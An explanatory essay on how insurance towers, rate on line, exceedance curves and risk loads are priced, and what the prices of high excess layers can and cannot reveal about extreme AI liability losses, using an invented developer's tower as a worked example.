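# What the Price of High Excess Insurance Layers Shows About Extreme AI Liability Losses

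## What is an insurance tower, and what does rate on line measure?

Liability insurance pays the damages a company owes when its products or conduct harm other people, and usually its legal bills too. A large company tends to need more coverage than any one insurer will sell, so its broker assembles a tower, a stack of policies from different insurers in which each policy starts to pay where the one below runs out. Policies near the top pay only after a very large loss, so an insurer pricing one has to judge how likely such a loss is.

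This makes the prices interesting even to people who aren't buying insurance. Nobody has a claims history for the worst harms that advanced AI systems might cause, but an insurer who sells high layers of cover to an AI developer still has to set a price and risk its own money on it. How much can an outsider learn from that price about AI losses of a few hundred million dollars, which fall inside a tower? Can they learn anything from it about losses of billions or trillions, which are far above the top of the tower?

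Researchers disagree about how much we could learn from insurers about AI risk. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurance could bring the information-gathering of markets to frontier AI, with developers' costs adjusting as market estimates of the likelihood and severity of the risks become more certain. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company.) A blog post from LawAI, a legal research institute, argues that liability insurers are unlikely to be able to model many of the most significant AI risks accurately. Both arguments are mainly about whether insurance would make AI safer, but they depend on what a premium contains. To understand that, we need to know some of the mechanics of insurance.

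### Building the tower

The primary policy is at the bottom of the tower. Its insurer pays the first dollars of a claim and usually runs the legal defense. Everything above it is excess insurance, which is sold in layers. Each layer has an attachment point, the loss size at which it starts to pay, and a limit, the most it can pay. A layer written as "$40m excess of $10m" pays the part of a loss between $10m and $50m. *Reinsurance* (Patrik 2001), a textbook chapter on the insurance that insurers buy for themselves, uses the same notation for a sample program: $3m excess of $2m, then $5m excess of $5m, then $10m excess of $10m. These layers leave no gaps, because each layer's attachment point plus its limit equals the next layer's attachment point.

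Now take an invented AI developer with $500m of cover. It has a $10m primary policy with no deductible, and five layers above it:

| Policy | Attachment point | Limit | Pays on a $250m loss | Pays on a second $250m loss in the same year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary | $0 | $10m | $10m | $0 |
| $40m excess of $10m | $10m | $40m | $40m | $0 |
| $50m excess of $50m | $50m | $50m | $50m | $0 |
| $100m excess of $100m | $100m | $100m | $100m | $0 |
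| $100m excess of $200m | $200m | $100m | $50m | $50m |
| $200m excess of $300m | $300m | $200m | $0 | $200m |
| Total | | $500m | $250m | $250m |

The top of the tower, the loss size above which no policy pays, is $500m, a realistic figure for a big industrial company. Chubb's *Liability Limit Benchmark & Large Loss Profile by Industry Sector 2025* (2025) reports that the median oil and gas company among the insurer's clients carried $500m of liability limits at the end of 2024. The median was $375m for railways, $300m for manufacturers and $218m for life sciences companies. These figures do not show how much cover real AI developers buy. Lockton's *Abundant capacity offset by unyielding severity*, a broker's market report from March 2026, describes the stand-alone AI liability market as still in its infancy.

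The example has only six policies, but large organizations can have dozens of layers. PropertyCasualty360's *Structuring umbrella and excess coverage layers for catastrophe protection* (2025) explains that this is usually because a single insurer lacks the capacity for the whole amount or does not want to cover it all. Capacity is the total limit that insurers are willing to commit to one buyer or one kind of risk. One insurer might once have written $100m excess of $25m, but PropertyCasualty360's *The Vanishing Umbrella* (2026) reports that brokers now fill towers in slices of $10m to $25m, with 8 to 15 insurers taking part. Insurance Journal (2026) quotes the broker Marsh as saying that some insurers would put up at most $10m per risk on US excess liability. The example's top layer alone would need eight insurers at $25m each, or twenty at $10m each.

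Lockton, by contrast, calls capacity "abundant". The two accounts can both be true, because the market can have plenty of capital while each underwriter takes on only a small share of any one company's risk. Lockton's *Underwriting discipline holds amid growing exposures*, from July 2026, lists smaller commitments and more sharing of layers among the ways insurers were guarding against large verdicts.

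Different types of insurers tend to cover different layers of the tower. Ordinary commercial insurers write the primary policy and often the first layer above it, which may be an "umbrella", a policy that can also cover some claims the primary does not. Surplus lines insurers, who take risks that regularly licensed insurers turn down, and the syndicates of Lloyd's of London have traditionally covered much of the rest. Bermuda insurers specialize in the top layers. Intelligent Insurer's *Volatility, discipline and the changing shape of excess casualty* describes the island's traditional role in North American liability as supplying capacity at the top of the tower, and Chubb's *High Excess Insurance for Global Clients* advertises a Bermuda operation that sells "high excess products" to large multinationals. The people who price the top of a tower therefore often have no role in pricing the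 bottom, and may never handle small claims.

### Whose terms apply

Excess policies usually "follow form", meaning that they adopt the terms of a policy lower down, so that these insurers don't each write their own definition of a covered loss. This also lets an excess policy be much shorter than the policy it follows. In Lowenstein Sandler's *Avoiding the Bait and Switch*, a conversation between two lawyers, one of them describes a 98-page primary policy with a five-page excess policy above it.

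In 2017, for example, Liberty Mutual sold the City of Austin, Texas, $25m of cover above a $25m umbrella from Allied World (Liberty Mutual, 2017). Liberty Mutual's policy adopts the umbrella's terms, definitions and exclusions as they stood on the first day. If Allied World later broadens its cover, Liberty Mutual doesn't have to follow unless it agrees in writing. Liberty Mutual also added its own exclusions for asbestos and nuclear liability, which apply regardless of what the umbrella provides. According to PropertyCasualty360, excess policies should be at least as broad as the policies they follow, but they seldom are.

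Insurers price a layer for the losses its wording covers. If the $200m layer at the top of the example tower excluded AI harms, its premium would contain no information about them, even if every policy underneath covered them in full.

Policies also differ on when a lower layer counts as used up. Under the Austin policy, it does once the city or the underlying insurers have paid the money or a court has held them liable for it. The City of Sierra Madre's *Follow Form Excess Liability Coverage Form*, a sample wording on the Californian city's website, requires the underlying insurer to have actually paid, and puts the risk of that insurer's insolvency on the buyer. If the upper layers have a clause like that, one bankrupt insurer in the middle of a tower could leave the buyer without the cover above it.

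### A $250m loss goes up the tower

Suppose the developer's system causes an accident and a court awards $250m, with every policy following form and every insurer solvent. The primary insurer pays its full $10m limit, and the next three layers pay their full limits of $40m, $50m and $100m, for a total of $200m. The layer of $100m excess of $200m pays the remaining $50m, which is half its limit. The insurers at the top, attaching at $300m, pay nothing.

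How much a policy pays for a second accident in the same year depends on the kind of limit it has. A per-occurrence limit caps what the policy pays for any one event. An aggregate limit caps what it pays for all events in the policy period, normally a year. Real policies commonly have both, though the Sierra Madre form applies its aggregate limit only to kinds of harm for which the policy below also has an aggregate limit. The form's limits are not restored once they are used up.

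In the example, suppose each policy's annual aggregate limit equals its per-occurrence limit and applies to all losses. The first accident uses up the bottom $250m of the tower. Under the Austin wording, when earlier payments have reduced the aggregate limits underneath, the excess policy pays above whatever remains, and when nothing remains it becomes the lowest policy. A second loss of $250m would therefore use the $50m left in the half-spent layer and then the entire top layer. The top layer's insurers would lose $200m in a year when no single accident cost more than $250m. With aggregate limits, a high layer is exposed to the year's total losses, whether they come from one enormous disaster or several smaller ones.

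Defense costs can also count toward the limit. The Sierra Madre form deducts them from it, so a $250m award that cost $20m to contest would use up $270m of the tower.

If the loss is instead $5bn, each of the six policies pays its limit, for a total of $500m, and the developer owes the remaining $4.5bn, which it may not have. The insurers would pay the same $500m if the loss were $5tn. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argues that insurers could offer AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates. A tower of that size would cover all or most of the $5bn loss but very little of the $5tn loss.

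The top of a tower also depends partly on how easy cover is to get, so we shouldn't read it as the buyer's estimate of the worst that could happen. The median railway in Chubb's data bought $850m of cover in 2015 and only $375m in 2024, although Chubb reports that large losses are growing more frequent and more severe in every sector it follows. PropertyCasualty360 reports that cover has become so hard to get that some buyers now go "bare" at the top, carrying the last $50m to $100m of a possible catastrophe themselves.

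### Rate on line

Underwriters compare the prices of layers of different sizes by their rate on line, which is a layer's premium divided by its limit. A premium of $1m for $100m of cover is a rate on line of 1%. The term comes from reinsurance. Guy Carpenter's *Reinsurance Terminology*, a broker's glossary, labels it British and says Americans tend to quote the inverse, the payback period, which is the number of years of premium needed to equal the limit (100 in this example). Liability brokers often express the same quantity as a "price per million" of cover, so a rate on line of 1% is $10,000 per million.

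Why would anyone read this as a probability? Think of the $100m layer as a bet. In a year without a huge loss the insurer keeps $1m. In a year with a loss that runs right through the layer, it pays out $100m. Let p be the annual chance of such a loss, and ignore for the moment anything that takes only part of the layer. The insurer's expected payment is p × $100m, and it breaks even when this equals the premium:

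p × $100m = $1m, so p = 1%.

The insurer breaks even when the yearly chance of a total loss equals the rate on line. A 1% rate therefore looks like the price of a one-in-a-hundred-year total loss, just as a one-cent ticket that pays a dollar looks like it has a 1% chance of winning. Unlike most people who give probabilities of AI catastrophe, the insurer loses money if it has the odds badly wrong.

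Some reinsurers have set prices by starting with an estimate of how often a total loss will occur. The Singapore Reinsurers' Association defines payback as a rating method of this kind. If records or projections indicate a total loss once in five years, the price is the limit divided by five, before expenses and profit. If every underwriter priced this way and charged nothing extra, dividing the premium by the limit would give the underwriter's exact estimate of the annual frequency of total losses.

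Even before accounting for expenses and profit, a layer's price alone is not enough to work out the chance of a loss reaching it, because a loss may use up only part of the layer. The $250m loss above took half of a $100m layer. A $1m premium for such a layer breaks even at a 1% annual chance of losing all of it or a 2% annual chance of losing half.

Clark (1996) notes in *Basics of Reinsurance Pricing*, a study note for actuaries, that the payback approach raises the question of how many years of premium it takes to cover a single loss but does not really answer it. A payback period of 100 years could also be misread to mean that exactly one total loss will occur each century. If the chance of a total loss is 1% every year, independently, the chance of at least one in a century is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, and the chance of two or more is about 26%.

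A change in price doesn't necessarily reflect a change in the odds of a loss. In the first quarter of 2026, the median price per million for excess liability cover was up 7.6% on a year earlier, according to Lockton. In the example, that increase would turn a 1% rate into 1.076%, and a hundred-year loss into a 93-year loss. Underwriters may have come to think large verdicts were that much more likely. But Lockton also describes a market unsure whether its past increases had been enough, so some of the rise may be insurers making up for earlier increases that were too small.

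Clark thinks the payback approach is mainly useful for comparing layers. If a low layer costs 50% on line, the layers above it should have progressively lower rates. When a tower's policies share the same terms, a loss can't reach $300m without first exhausting the layers below, so a dollar of cover at the top can never be more likely to pay out than a dollar lower down. How quickly the rates fall from one layer to the next therefore gives a clue, which no single rate on line can, to how quickly the insurers expect losses to become rarer as they get larger.

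## How does a loss distribution turn into layer prices?

Actuaries use an exceedance curve to measure how quickly losses become rarer as they get larger. The curve, S(x), gives the chance that a year's loss exceeds x, so it never rises as x grows. "Loss" here means the year's covered total, because the example tower has aggregate limits. If S($100m) is 1%, the company has a one-in-a-hundred chance each year of losing more than $100m.

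### Expected loss as an area

The top layer of the example tower pays the part of a loss between $300m and $500m. Imagine cutting it into 200 slices of $1m each. The lowest slice pays in full if the year's loss reaches $301m and pays nothing if the loss stays below $300m, so its expected payment is very close to $1m times S($300m). The next slice has an expected payment of about $1m times S($301m), and so on up to $500m. Adding up the slices gives the area under the exceedance curve between the layer's attachment point and its top. For a layer that runs from a to b:

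expected annual loss = ∫ₐᵇ S(x) dx

*The Mathematics of Excess of Loss Coverages and Retrospective Rating* (Lee, 1988) uses pictures to explain two ways of calculating the total loss in a layer. The first is to add up the part of each loss that falls inside the layer. The second is to divide the layer into thin strips and work out how often losses reach each one. Both give the same answer, but the second takes much less algebra.

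Loss on line is the expected loss divided by the layer's limit, which is b − a. An area divided by its width is an average height, so loss on line is the average of S(x) across the layer. The curve is highest at the bottom of the layer, where it equals the chance that a loss touches the layer at all. It is lowest at the top, where it equals the chance that a loss exhausts the layer. The average must fall between them:

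S(b) ≤ loss on line ≤ S(a)

If a layer's loss on line is 1%, it has at least a 1% chance of paying something and at most a 1% chance of paying its full limit. These two probabilities get closer as the layer gets narrower. *Pricing and Capital Allocation for Multiline Insurance Firms With Finite Assets* (2020) treats S(x), the probability that losses exceed x, as the expected loss per dollar of an extremely thin layer at x.

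### Loss on line in the example tower

Suppose the AI developer's exceedance curve is

S(x) = 1/x, with x in millions of dollars and x at least 10.

The developer then has a 10% chance each year of a loss above $10m, a 1% chance of one above $100m and a 0.2% chance of one above $500m. Like the tower, the curve is invented and uses no data on AI losses, but it makes the arithmetic easy to check.

A curve with this shape is called a Pareto tail. In its general form,

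S(x) = S(m) × (m/x)^α,

where m is the loss size at which the tail starts ($10m here) and α, the tail exponent, determines how fast the curve falls. Doubling the size of a loss divides its chance by 2^α. In the example α is 1, so a loss above $200m is half as likely as a loss above $100m. A smaller α means a heavier tail.

The area under 1/x between a and b is the natural logarithm of b/a. For the layer of $50m excess of $50m, that is ln(100/50) = 0.693, or $693,000 a year. Dividing by the $50m limit gives a loss on line of 1.39%. The same steps work for the other layers:

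| Layer | Chance of touching it | Chance of exhausting it | Expected annual loss | Loss on line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40m excess of $10m | 10% | 2% | $1.609m | 4.02% |
| $50m excess of $50m | 2% | 1% | $0.693m | 1.39% |
| $100m excess of $100m | 1% | 0.5% | $0.693m | 0.69% |
| $100m excess of $200m | 0.5% | 0.33% | $0.405m | 0.41% |
| $200m excess of $300m | 0.33% | 0.2% | $0.511m | 0.26% |

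The third layer has twice the limit of the second but the same expected loss. Each layer ends at double the loss size where it starts, and with an exponent of 1, all such layers have the same expected loss. The curve doesn't cover losses below $10m, so it can't be used to calculate the primary policy's loss on line. But that figure must be at least 10%, because a loss exhausts the policy one year in ten.

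The bounds are loosest for the layer of $40m excess of $10m. Its 4.02% is twice the chance of a total loss and less than half the chance of any loss, so it is a poor estimate of either.

Real premiums are higher, because they also have to cover the insurer's expenses and the risk it takes on.

### Estimating the curve from claims

For ordinary liability insurance, actuaries estimate the curve from past claims. Because they have many small claims and few large ones, they first price a low "basic" limit, often $100,000, and then multiply that price by an increased limits factor. This factor is the ratio of the expected cost of cover at a higher limit to the expected cost at the basic limit.

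Palmer (2006), in *Increased Limits Ratemaking for Liability Insurance*, illustrates the calculation with five claims of $50,000, $75,000, $150,000, $250,000 and $1.25m. A policy with a $100,000 limit pays the first two in full and $100,000 on each of the others, for an average of $85,000. With a $1m limit, it pays the first four in full and $1m on the last, for an average of $305,000. Each average is a limited average severity, the average claim size after capping every claim at the policy limit. Their ratio, 305,000 / 85,000 = 3.588, is the increased limits factor, so the higher limit should cost about 3.6 times as much before expenses.

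Most of that factor comes from a single $1.25m claim. Without it, the two averages would be $81,250 and $131,250, and the factor would fall to about 1.6. Palmer says that in practice an actuary should use a large number of losses, but one claim can still largely determine the factor at sizes where claims are sparse.

This calculation assumes that the sizes of claims don't depend on how many there are, and that customers who buy high limits have claims as often as customers who buy low ones. The expected cost at each limit is then the same claim frequency multiplied by a different average claim size. The frequency cancels in the ratio, so the calculation doesn't need the number of claims per year.

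Both assumptions look doubtful for AI. A fault in a model that thousands of businesses use could produce many claims at once, all of them large for the same reason. A developer that buys a $500m tower may also expect worse losses than one that buys $50m. Even where the assumptions hold, the number of claims still matters when a policy has an aggregate limit, and Palmer notes that actuaries usually handle such limits by simulating years with different numbers of claims.

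*On the Theory of Increased Limits and Excess of Loss Pricing* (Miccolis, 1977) set out the mathematics linking these factors to layers. The expected cost of an excess layer is the expected cost of a policy that covers losses from the first dollar to the top of the layer, minus the expected cost of one that stops at the layer's attachment point. With Palmer's five claims, the layer of $900,000 excess of $100,000 costs $305,000 − $85,000 = $220,000 per claim. If the company has one claim every ten years, the layer's expected loss is $22,000 a year and its loss on line is about 2.4%.

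Miccolis also showed that any set of increased limits factors implies an exceedance curve. The chance that a claim exceeds k equals the slope of the factors at k, multiplied by the limited average severity at the basic limit. The slope can't get steeper as limits rise, because that would imply a negative probability for some range of claims. Miccolis tested a table of factors very similar to ones that insurers had used until 1975, and found that the slope got steeper in five places. For example, an extra $1,000 of cover cost a third more between $500,000 and $750,000 than it did between $400,000 and $500,000. Since a table so similar to real ones broke this rule, we should be careful about inferring a precise loss curve from anyone's prices.

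### Claims that stop at the limit

The recorded size of a claim is usually what the insurer paid, which may be less than the harm. If the insurer paid the full limit of a $500,000 policy, the loss could have been $501,000 or $20m. Statisticians call such a record censored. Censoring has little effect on estimates for low layers, but it removes information about losses at the sizes where high layers begin.

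Palmer demonstrates the problem and its remedy on a set of 1,760 claims whose full sizes are known. Ten of them exceed $1m and 60 exceed $500,000. Palmer then supposes that 20% of the claims came from policies with a $100,000 limit, 30% from policies with a $500,000 limit and 50% from policies with a $1m limit, and caps each claim at its policy's limit. An actuary who treated the capped amounts as full claim sizes would estimate the average cost of the layer from $500,000 to $1m at $2,841 per claim, half the true figure of $5,682.

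To correct this, Palmer prices each slice of loss using only the policies that could have paid for all of it:

- For the first $100,000, all 1,760 claims count, and the average is $57,386.
- For the slice from $100,000 to $500,000, the policies with a $100,000 limit drop out. The other 1,408 claims put $71.2m into the slice, an average of $50,568.
- For the slice from $500,000 to $1m, only the 880 claims on policies with a $1m limit remain. They put $5m into it, an average of $5,682.

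The three averages add up to $113,636, which matches the answer from the complete data. (Dividing $5,682 by the slice's width of $500,000 gives 1.14%, which sits between the 0.57% of claims that exceeded $1m and the 3.41% that exceeded $500,000, as the bounds require.)

The correction works because some policies had a $1m limit. It cannot price the layer from $1m to $2m, because no policy paid anything above $1m and there are no claims to average. Palmer's original data contain ten claims above $1m, totaling $15m, so $5m of loss lay above the highest limit. None of that $5m appears in the shortened records, and reweighting the remaining claims cannot recover it.

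Claims on excess policies can fill in part of the gap. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which compiles claims data for US insurers, divides losses into intervals. For each interval, it calculates the share of claims passing the bottom that also passed the top, counting only policies that could have recorded both. Multiplying the shares together gives the exceedance curve. In Palmer's small illustration, the chance of a claim above $40,000 is 6/9 × 3/6 × 1/4, or one in twelve. The last share is based on four claims, and the only one that passed $40,000 was on an excess policy. The method can use any claims excess insurers have paid, but it can't go beyond the highest limit anyone bought, and well below that limit it already relies on a handful of events.

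### Extending the curve with a formula

Where claims are too sparse, actuaries replace the data with a formula. Palmer reports that ISO stopped trusting the observed curve above a certain point, generally between $600,000 and $1.5m, and very often replaced the rest with a Pareto tail. Those figures are from 2006, and inflation will have raised them. But the example tower's top layer attaches at $300m, 200 times the higher figure, so its price depends almost entirely on the exponent of the Pareto tail.

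To see how much the tail exponent matters, we can borrow a value from ordinary liability insurance. Morrill (2011), in *Introduction to Exposure Rating*, lists ISO curves for product liability, heavy trucks and accidents on business premises, with shape parameters between 1.38 and 1.68. For losses as large as the tower's, the shape parameter of these curves is practically the same as the tail exponent. We use 1.5 as a round number and keep the 10% chance of a loss above $10m, so S(x) = 0.1 × (10/x)^1.5. The area under S(x) between a and b is then 6.325 × (1/√a − 1/√b), in millions of dollars.

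| Layer | Loss on line, exponent 1 | Loss on line, exponent 1.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40m excess of $10m | 4.02% | 2.76% | 1.5 |
| $50m excess of $50m | 1.39% | 0.52% | 2.6 |
| $100m excess of $100m | 0.69% | 0.19% | 3.7 |
| $100m excess of $200m | 0.41% | 0.082% | 4.9 |
| $200m excess of $300m | 0.26% | 0.041% | 6.2 |

The two curves give the same frequency of losses above $10m. Their expected losses differ by less than half in the layer just above $10m, but by a factor of six in the top layer, where the expected loss falls from $511,000 a year to $82,000.

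An insurer could not soon learn from experience which curve is right. The developer has a 90% chance of going ten years without a loss above $100m if the exponent is 1, and a 97% chance if it is 1.5, so a decade without such a loss would hardly favor either curve.

The exponent also affects how much inflation raises the cost of high layers. Attachment points stay fixed while claims grow, so more claims cross them each year even if accidents become no more frequent. In one of Palmer's examples, increasing six claims by 10% each raises the cost of a layer of $250,000 excess of $250,000 by 3.5%, and the cost of $1m excess of $1m by 23.3%. In the example tower, a 10% increase in all losses would raise the expected cost of every layer attaching at $50m or higher by 10% if the exponent is 1 and by about 15% if it is 1.5.

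### Pricing a layer without claims

For most AI losses, an actuary doesn't even have the claims that would fix the curve at $10m. The simplest method, averaging past losses in the layer, gives zero, and it could do so for every layer of an AI tower. Morrill describes a milder version of this problem that reinsurers often meet. Suppose a reinsurer is pricing $750,000 excess of $250,000, and the largest past loss, after adjusting for inflation, is $500,000. Past losses give the same cost for this layer as for one that ends at $500,000, so the top $500,000 of cover would be free. Actuaries call this "free cover", but they don't believe it should be free.

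Fackler (2014), in *Rating without data*, treats an absence of losses as information. The usual estimate of frequency is the number of losses divided by the number of years. Fackler replaces the number of losses with a slightly higher figure, which is 0.89 when there have been none, so ten years without a loss give a frequency of 0.89 / 10 = 8.9%. Fackler applies this to a property catastrophe layer of €100m excess of €50m, using a tail exponent of 0.8 taken from market experience. The average payment is then €61.3m when a loss reaches the layer, and the expected loss is about €5.5m a year, or 5.5% on line.

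If a loss then occurs, the estimate rises to 7.5%. The rise is the same whether the loss was €55m or €130m, because Fackler doesn't think one loss is enough evidence about the tail to justify changing the exponent.

Fackler chose 0.89 partly so that a new loss would not raise the premium too sharply, and lists alternatives from 0.5 to 1.27. After ten years without a loss, these give frequencies between 5% and 12.7%, so the choice alone can change the price by a factor of 2.5. If the AI developer had ten years without a loss above $10m, the formula would give 8.9%, close to the 10% in the example. But applying the formula directly to the top layer would also put the chance of a loss reaching it at 8.9%, about 27 times the example's figure. It makes more sense to estimate a frequency low in the tower and use a curve to extrapolate to the top.

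The method also requires the past to represent the future, so Fackler assumes no structural changes over the period. AI developers don't meet that condition if their systems can do things this year that they couldn't do last year, and most haven't been selling comparable systems for ten years.

The more common approach is exposure rating, which uses a curve based on other companies' claims and needs no losses in the layer. Mata and Verheyen write in *An Improved Method for Experience Rating Reinsurance Treaties using Exposure Rating Techniques* that US actuaries commonly use ISO's curves as benchmarks for the kinds of insurance that ISO covers, and that for other kinds reinsurers often fit curves to data from the insurer they are covering. Palumbo and DeLucca, in *Intro to Experience & Exposure Rating*, recommend exposure rating for a new line of business but advise against it when no industry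 data are available, and AI liability is both new and without industry data.

So an underwriter has to decide which existing industry AI most resembles. The choice matters even among Morrill's curves. With the same 10% chance of a loss above $10m, the top layer's loss on line would be 0.064% at an exponent of 1.38 and 0.021% at 1.68. Morrill's first warning about exposure rating is that the chosen curve may not reflect the customer's business. The curves may also stop below the losses that high layers cover. The table of increased limits factors in Palumbo and DeLucca's worked example ends at $12m, just above where the example tower's excess layers start.

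Actuaries who trust their estimate for a lower layer can also borrow only the ratio between two layers from another curve, and multiply their estimate by it to price the upper layer. In Morrill's example, the lower layer costs 11% of the reinsured company's premium, and the borrowed curve makes the upper layer half as expensive, so it costs 5.5%. Suppose an actuary were confident that the developer's layer of $40m excess of $10m had a loss on line of 3%. The top layer's loss on line would then be 0.19% with an exponent of 1 and 0.045% with an exponent of 1.5. Better knowledge of small AI losses would therefore settle the curve's level but leave its slope as uncertain as before.

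Underwriters can supplement a curve with scenarios, in which they describe a specific disaster and estimate its cost and yearly probability. Suppose an underwriter adds a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of an AI failure that costs $1bn, on top of the losses already in the curve. Like any loss above $500m, this would exhaust the whole tower, so it adds about 0.1 percentage points to the loss on line of every layer. For the $40m layer, the loss on line rises from 4.02% to 4.12%, a barely noticeable change. For the top layer, it rises from 0.26% to 0.36%, or from 0.041% to 0.141% with the lighter tail. With the lighter tail, more than two-thirds of the top layer's expected loss therefore comes from a probability that the underwriter made up.

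Combining these estimates takes judgment too. Palumbo and DeLucca say that actuaries often use judgment to decide how much weight to give a company's own experience, and they warn that "after all that fancy work, your selection will be wrong". Fackler reports that the clean-years formula often produces lower prices than expert judgment or curves from completely different markets. The experts may be allowing for disasters that a short clean record could easily miss, so their higher prices don't show that they charge too much.

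Miccolis wrote when insurers had little experience of liability losses above even $500,000, and expected that pricing high limits would always need judgment. Miccolis considers it reasonable to assume a curve when reliable data are lacking, and thinks that even a subjective choice of curve is better than picking the price of each limit directly. A curve commits the actuary to definite probabilities that a colleague can dispute. For example, an underwriter who derives the top layer's price of 0.26% from S(x) = 1/x, rather than picking it directly, is also claiming that losses above $300m happen once in 300 years.

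## What besides expected loss goes into the price of a top layer?

No insurer would sell the example tower's top layer for its loss on line of 0.26%. At that rate, the layer's insurers would risk losing $200m with no expected profit. They therefore add expenses and a risk load to the expected loss. The risk load is the charge for the capital behind the policy and for uncertainty about losses.

Risk load and expenses are a modest part of the price of an ordinary contract. Kreps (1998), in *Investment-Equivalent Reinsurance Pricing*, prices a one-year reinsurance contract with an average loss of $1m and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely losses vary around the average) of $2m. The premium is $1.38m, of which about 70% covers expected losses, 17% is risk load and 13% is expenses. For a layer that will probably never pay, almost the whole premium can be risk load.

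### The cost of keeping $200m ready

Kreps starts with the money an insurer needs to have on hand. The insurer chooses a safety level, such as the loss exceeded in only one year in a thousand, and keeps enough to pay it. But if the chance of any loss to a layer in a year is below one in a thousand, the thousand-year loss is zero, and by this standard the insurer wouldn't need to hold anything. For high layers, Kreps therefore sets the safety level at the full limit.

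Suppose one insurer sells the whole top layer, and a loss is so unlikely that its expected cost is practically zero. The insurer's shareholders want a return of 12% a year, and government securities pay 4%. Kreps's reasoning then gives the price in four steps:

1. The insurer must have $200m at the end of the year whatever happens, so it buys $192.3m of government securities, which grow to $200m.
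2. The premium pays for some of these securities, and the shareholders pay for the rest.
3. If there is no loss, the shareholders get the whole $200m. To earn 12%, they can put in at most $200m / 1.12 = $178.6m.
4. The buyer has to pay the other $13.7m, which is 6.9% of the limit.

The buyer is compensating the shareholders for leaving their money in securities that earn 4% when they could have earned 12% elsewhere. For a target return y and a risk-free rate r, the general formula is

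minimum rate on line = (y − r) / ((1 + r)(1 + y)),

which here is 0.08 / (1.04 × 1.12) = 6.9%. The probability of a loss doesn't appear in it. Kreps points out that real underwriters also have a minimum rate on line, and that they generally justify it as a charge for using the insurer's capital.

If a loss is possible, Kreps's equations simplify to

rate on line = minimum + p / (1 + y),

where p is the annual chance of a total loss. Treat the example's top layer as all-or-nothing, so that p equals its loss on line. The price is then 7.10% with a tail exponent of 1 and 6.90% with an exponent of 1.5. The expected loss differs by a factor of six between these two cases, but the price differs by less than 3%. Shareholders who wanted 12.25% instead of 12% would raise the price by about as much.

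The minimum varies a lot with the insurer's circumstances. Kreps's illustration uses a target return of 5.3% and a risk-free rate of 3.6%, which would give a minimum of 1.6% of the limit. Kreps also considers an insurer that leaves its money in riskier investments and buys options guaranteeing at least the risk-free return. With the same figures, this typically halves the minimum. Liability claims can take years to arrive, which raises it. If the insurer had to keep the $200m ready for three years to cover one year's accidents, the minimum would be 17.7% with a target return of 12% and a risk-free rate of 4%.

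Kreps also requires that the insurer's return be no more volatile than that of the investment it gave up. The capital needed to meet this condition is proportional to the standard deviation of the losses. For an all-or-nothing layer, the standard deviation is roughly the limit times the square root of p, the chance of a total loss, so it approaches zero as losses become rarer. If the alternative is a stock with a 12% return and a 20% standard deviation (one of Kreps's examples), volatility sets the price only when p is above about 3%. In the example tower, volatility would set the price of the layer of $40m excess of $10m, and the cost of holding the full limit would set the price of every layer above it.

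### Why pooling lowers the price

Kreps regards these prices as a maximum because they are calculated as if each contract were the insurer's only business. An insurer with many policies can keep the same dollar ready for several of them, since they rarely all have losses in the same year, but pricing each policy on its own amounts to assuming that they do. When Kreps combines two independent copies of the $1m contract, the risk load for the pair is 70.4% of the sum of their separate risk loads.

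The saving is much bigger when an insurer takes small shares of many remote layers. Suppose it takes $10m of the top layer in each of twenty unrelated towers, and each layer has a 0.26% chance of a total loss. The insurer has promised $200m in total, but three or more layers would have a loss in only about one year in 55,000. Holding $20m therefore meets the one-in-a-thousand standard. Kreps's equations then give a price of 0.9% on line, compared with 7.1% if the insurer has nothing else to pool the layer with, even though the buyer's risk is the same in both cases.

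This works only if the twenty towers are unrelated. If one faulty AI model could hit many of the buyers at once, the insurer would need to hold closer to the full $200m. A high price for AI cover could therefore mean that insurers expect losses to occur together, even if they think a large loss at any one company is very unlikely.

Pooling is incomplete even for natural disasters, which insurers have covered for much longer. Fu and Khury, in *Optimal Layers for Catastrophe Reinsurance*, cite a 2001 finding by the economist Froot that reinsurance premiums for some remote layers were as much as 20 times expected losses. Froot considered eight explanations for why insurers buy so little of this cover and thought the most powerful were limits on supply, including too little reinsurance capital and reinsurers' market power. Fu and Khury add that no reinsurer is big enough to diversify catastrophe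 risk away completely.

### What investors charge for rare losses

The risk load in a liability premium is hard to measure because insurers don't usually publish the expected loss they used. It is easier to measure in catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose some or all of it if a specified disaster happens. In return they receive a spread, which is interest above a benchmark rate and plays the same role as a rate on line. The offering documents state an expected loss calculated with a disaster model, and subtracting it from the spread gives the load.

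Lane (2000), in *Pricing Risk Transfer Transactions*, did this for 16 tranches issued between March 1999 and March 2000. (A tranche is a slice of a bond issue with its own level of risk, much like a layer.) Lane compared each load with the frequency of losses, meaning the annual chance that investors lose anything, and with their severity, meaning the average share of the money lost when that happens. The best fit was

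load = 0.55 × frequency^0.495 × severity^0.574.

This equation explained about 84% of the variation in the logarithm of the load. The exponent on frequency is very close to one-half, so the load is roughly proportional to the square root of the chance of a loss, as it is under Kreps's volatility condition. If losses become 100 times rarer and severity stays the same, the expected loss falls 100-fold but the load falls only about tenfold.

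Lane's sample included three tranches of Atlas Re, a bond that covered the reinsurer SCOR. The table compares them with four tranches of Buttonwood Re, which the Florida home insurer Mangrove issued in 2026 to cover storm losses. The Buttonwood figures come from Artemis' *Mangrove secures upsized $111m of reinsurance from debut Buttonwood Re cat bond*.

| Tranche | Expected annual loss | Spread | Spread divided by expected loss |
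|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Re C (2000) | 3.24% | 14.19% | 4.4 |
| Atlas Re B (2000) | 0.23% | 3.75% | 16 |
| Atlas Re A (2000) | 0.11% | 2.74% | 25 |
| Buttonwood Re C (2026) | 2.59% | 8.0% | 3.1 |
| Buttonwood Re B (2026) | 1.71% | 6.5% | 3.8 |
| Buttonwood Re A (2026) | 1.10% | 5.0% | 4.5 |
| Buttonwood Re D (2026) | 0.13% | 6.0% | 46 |

From Atlas Re C to Atlas Re A, the expected loss falls 29-fold but the spread falls only fivefold. The last column, which bond investors call the multiple, therefore rises from about 4 to 25. Someone who read the 2.74% spread on Atlas Re A as the chance of losing everything would overestimate the modeled risk by a factor of 25.

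The Atlas tranches may exaggerate the effect, because Lane found that all three paid investors more than the equation predicted. Even with a published model, similar risks sold at very different prices. A tranche of Mosaic, another bond in the sample, had almost the same frequency and severity as Atlas Re C, but its load was 5.5% when it was issued in March 1999, while Atlas Re C's was 10.95% a year later.

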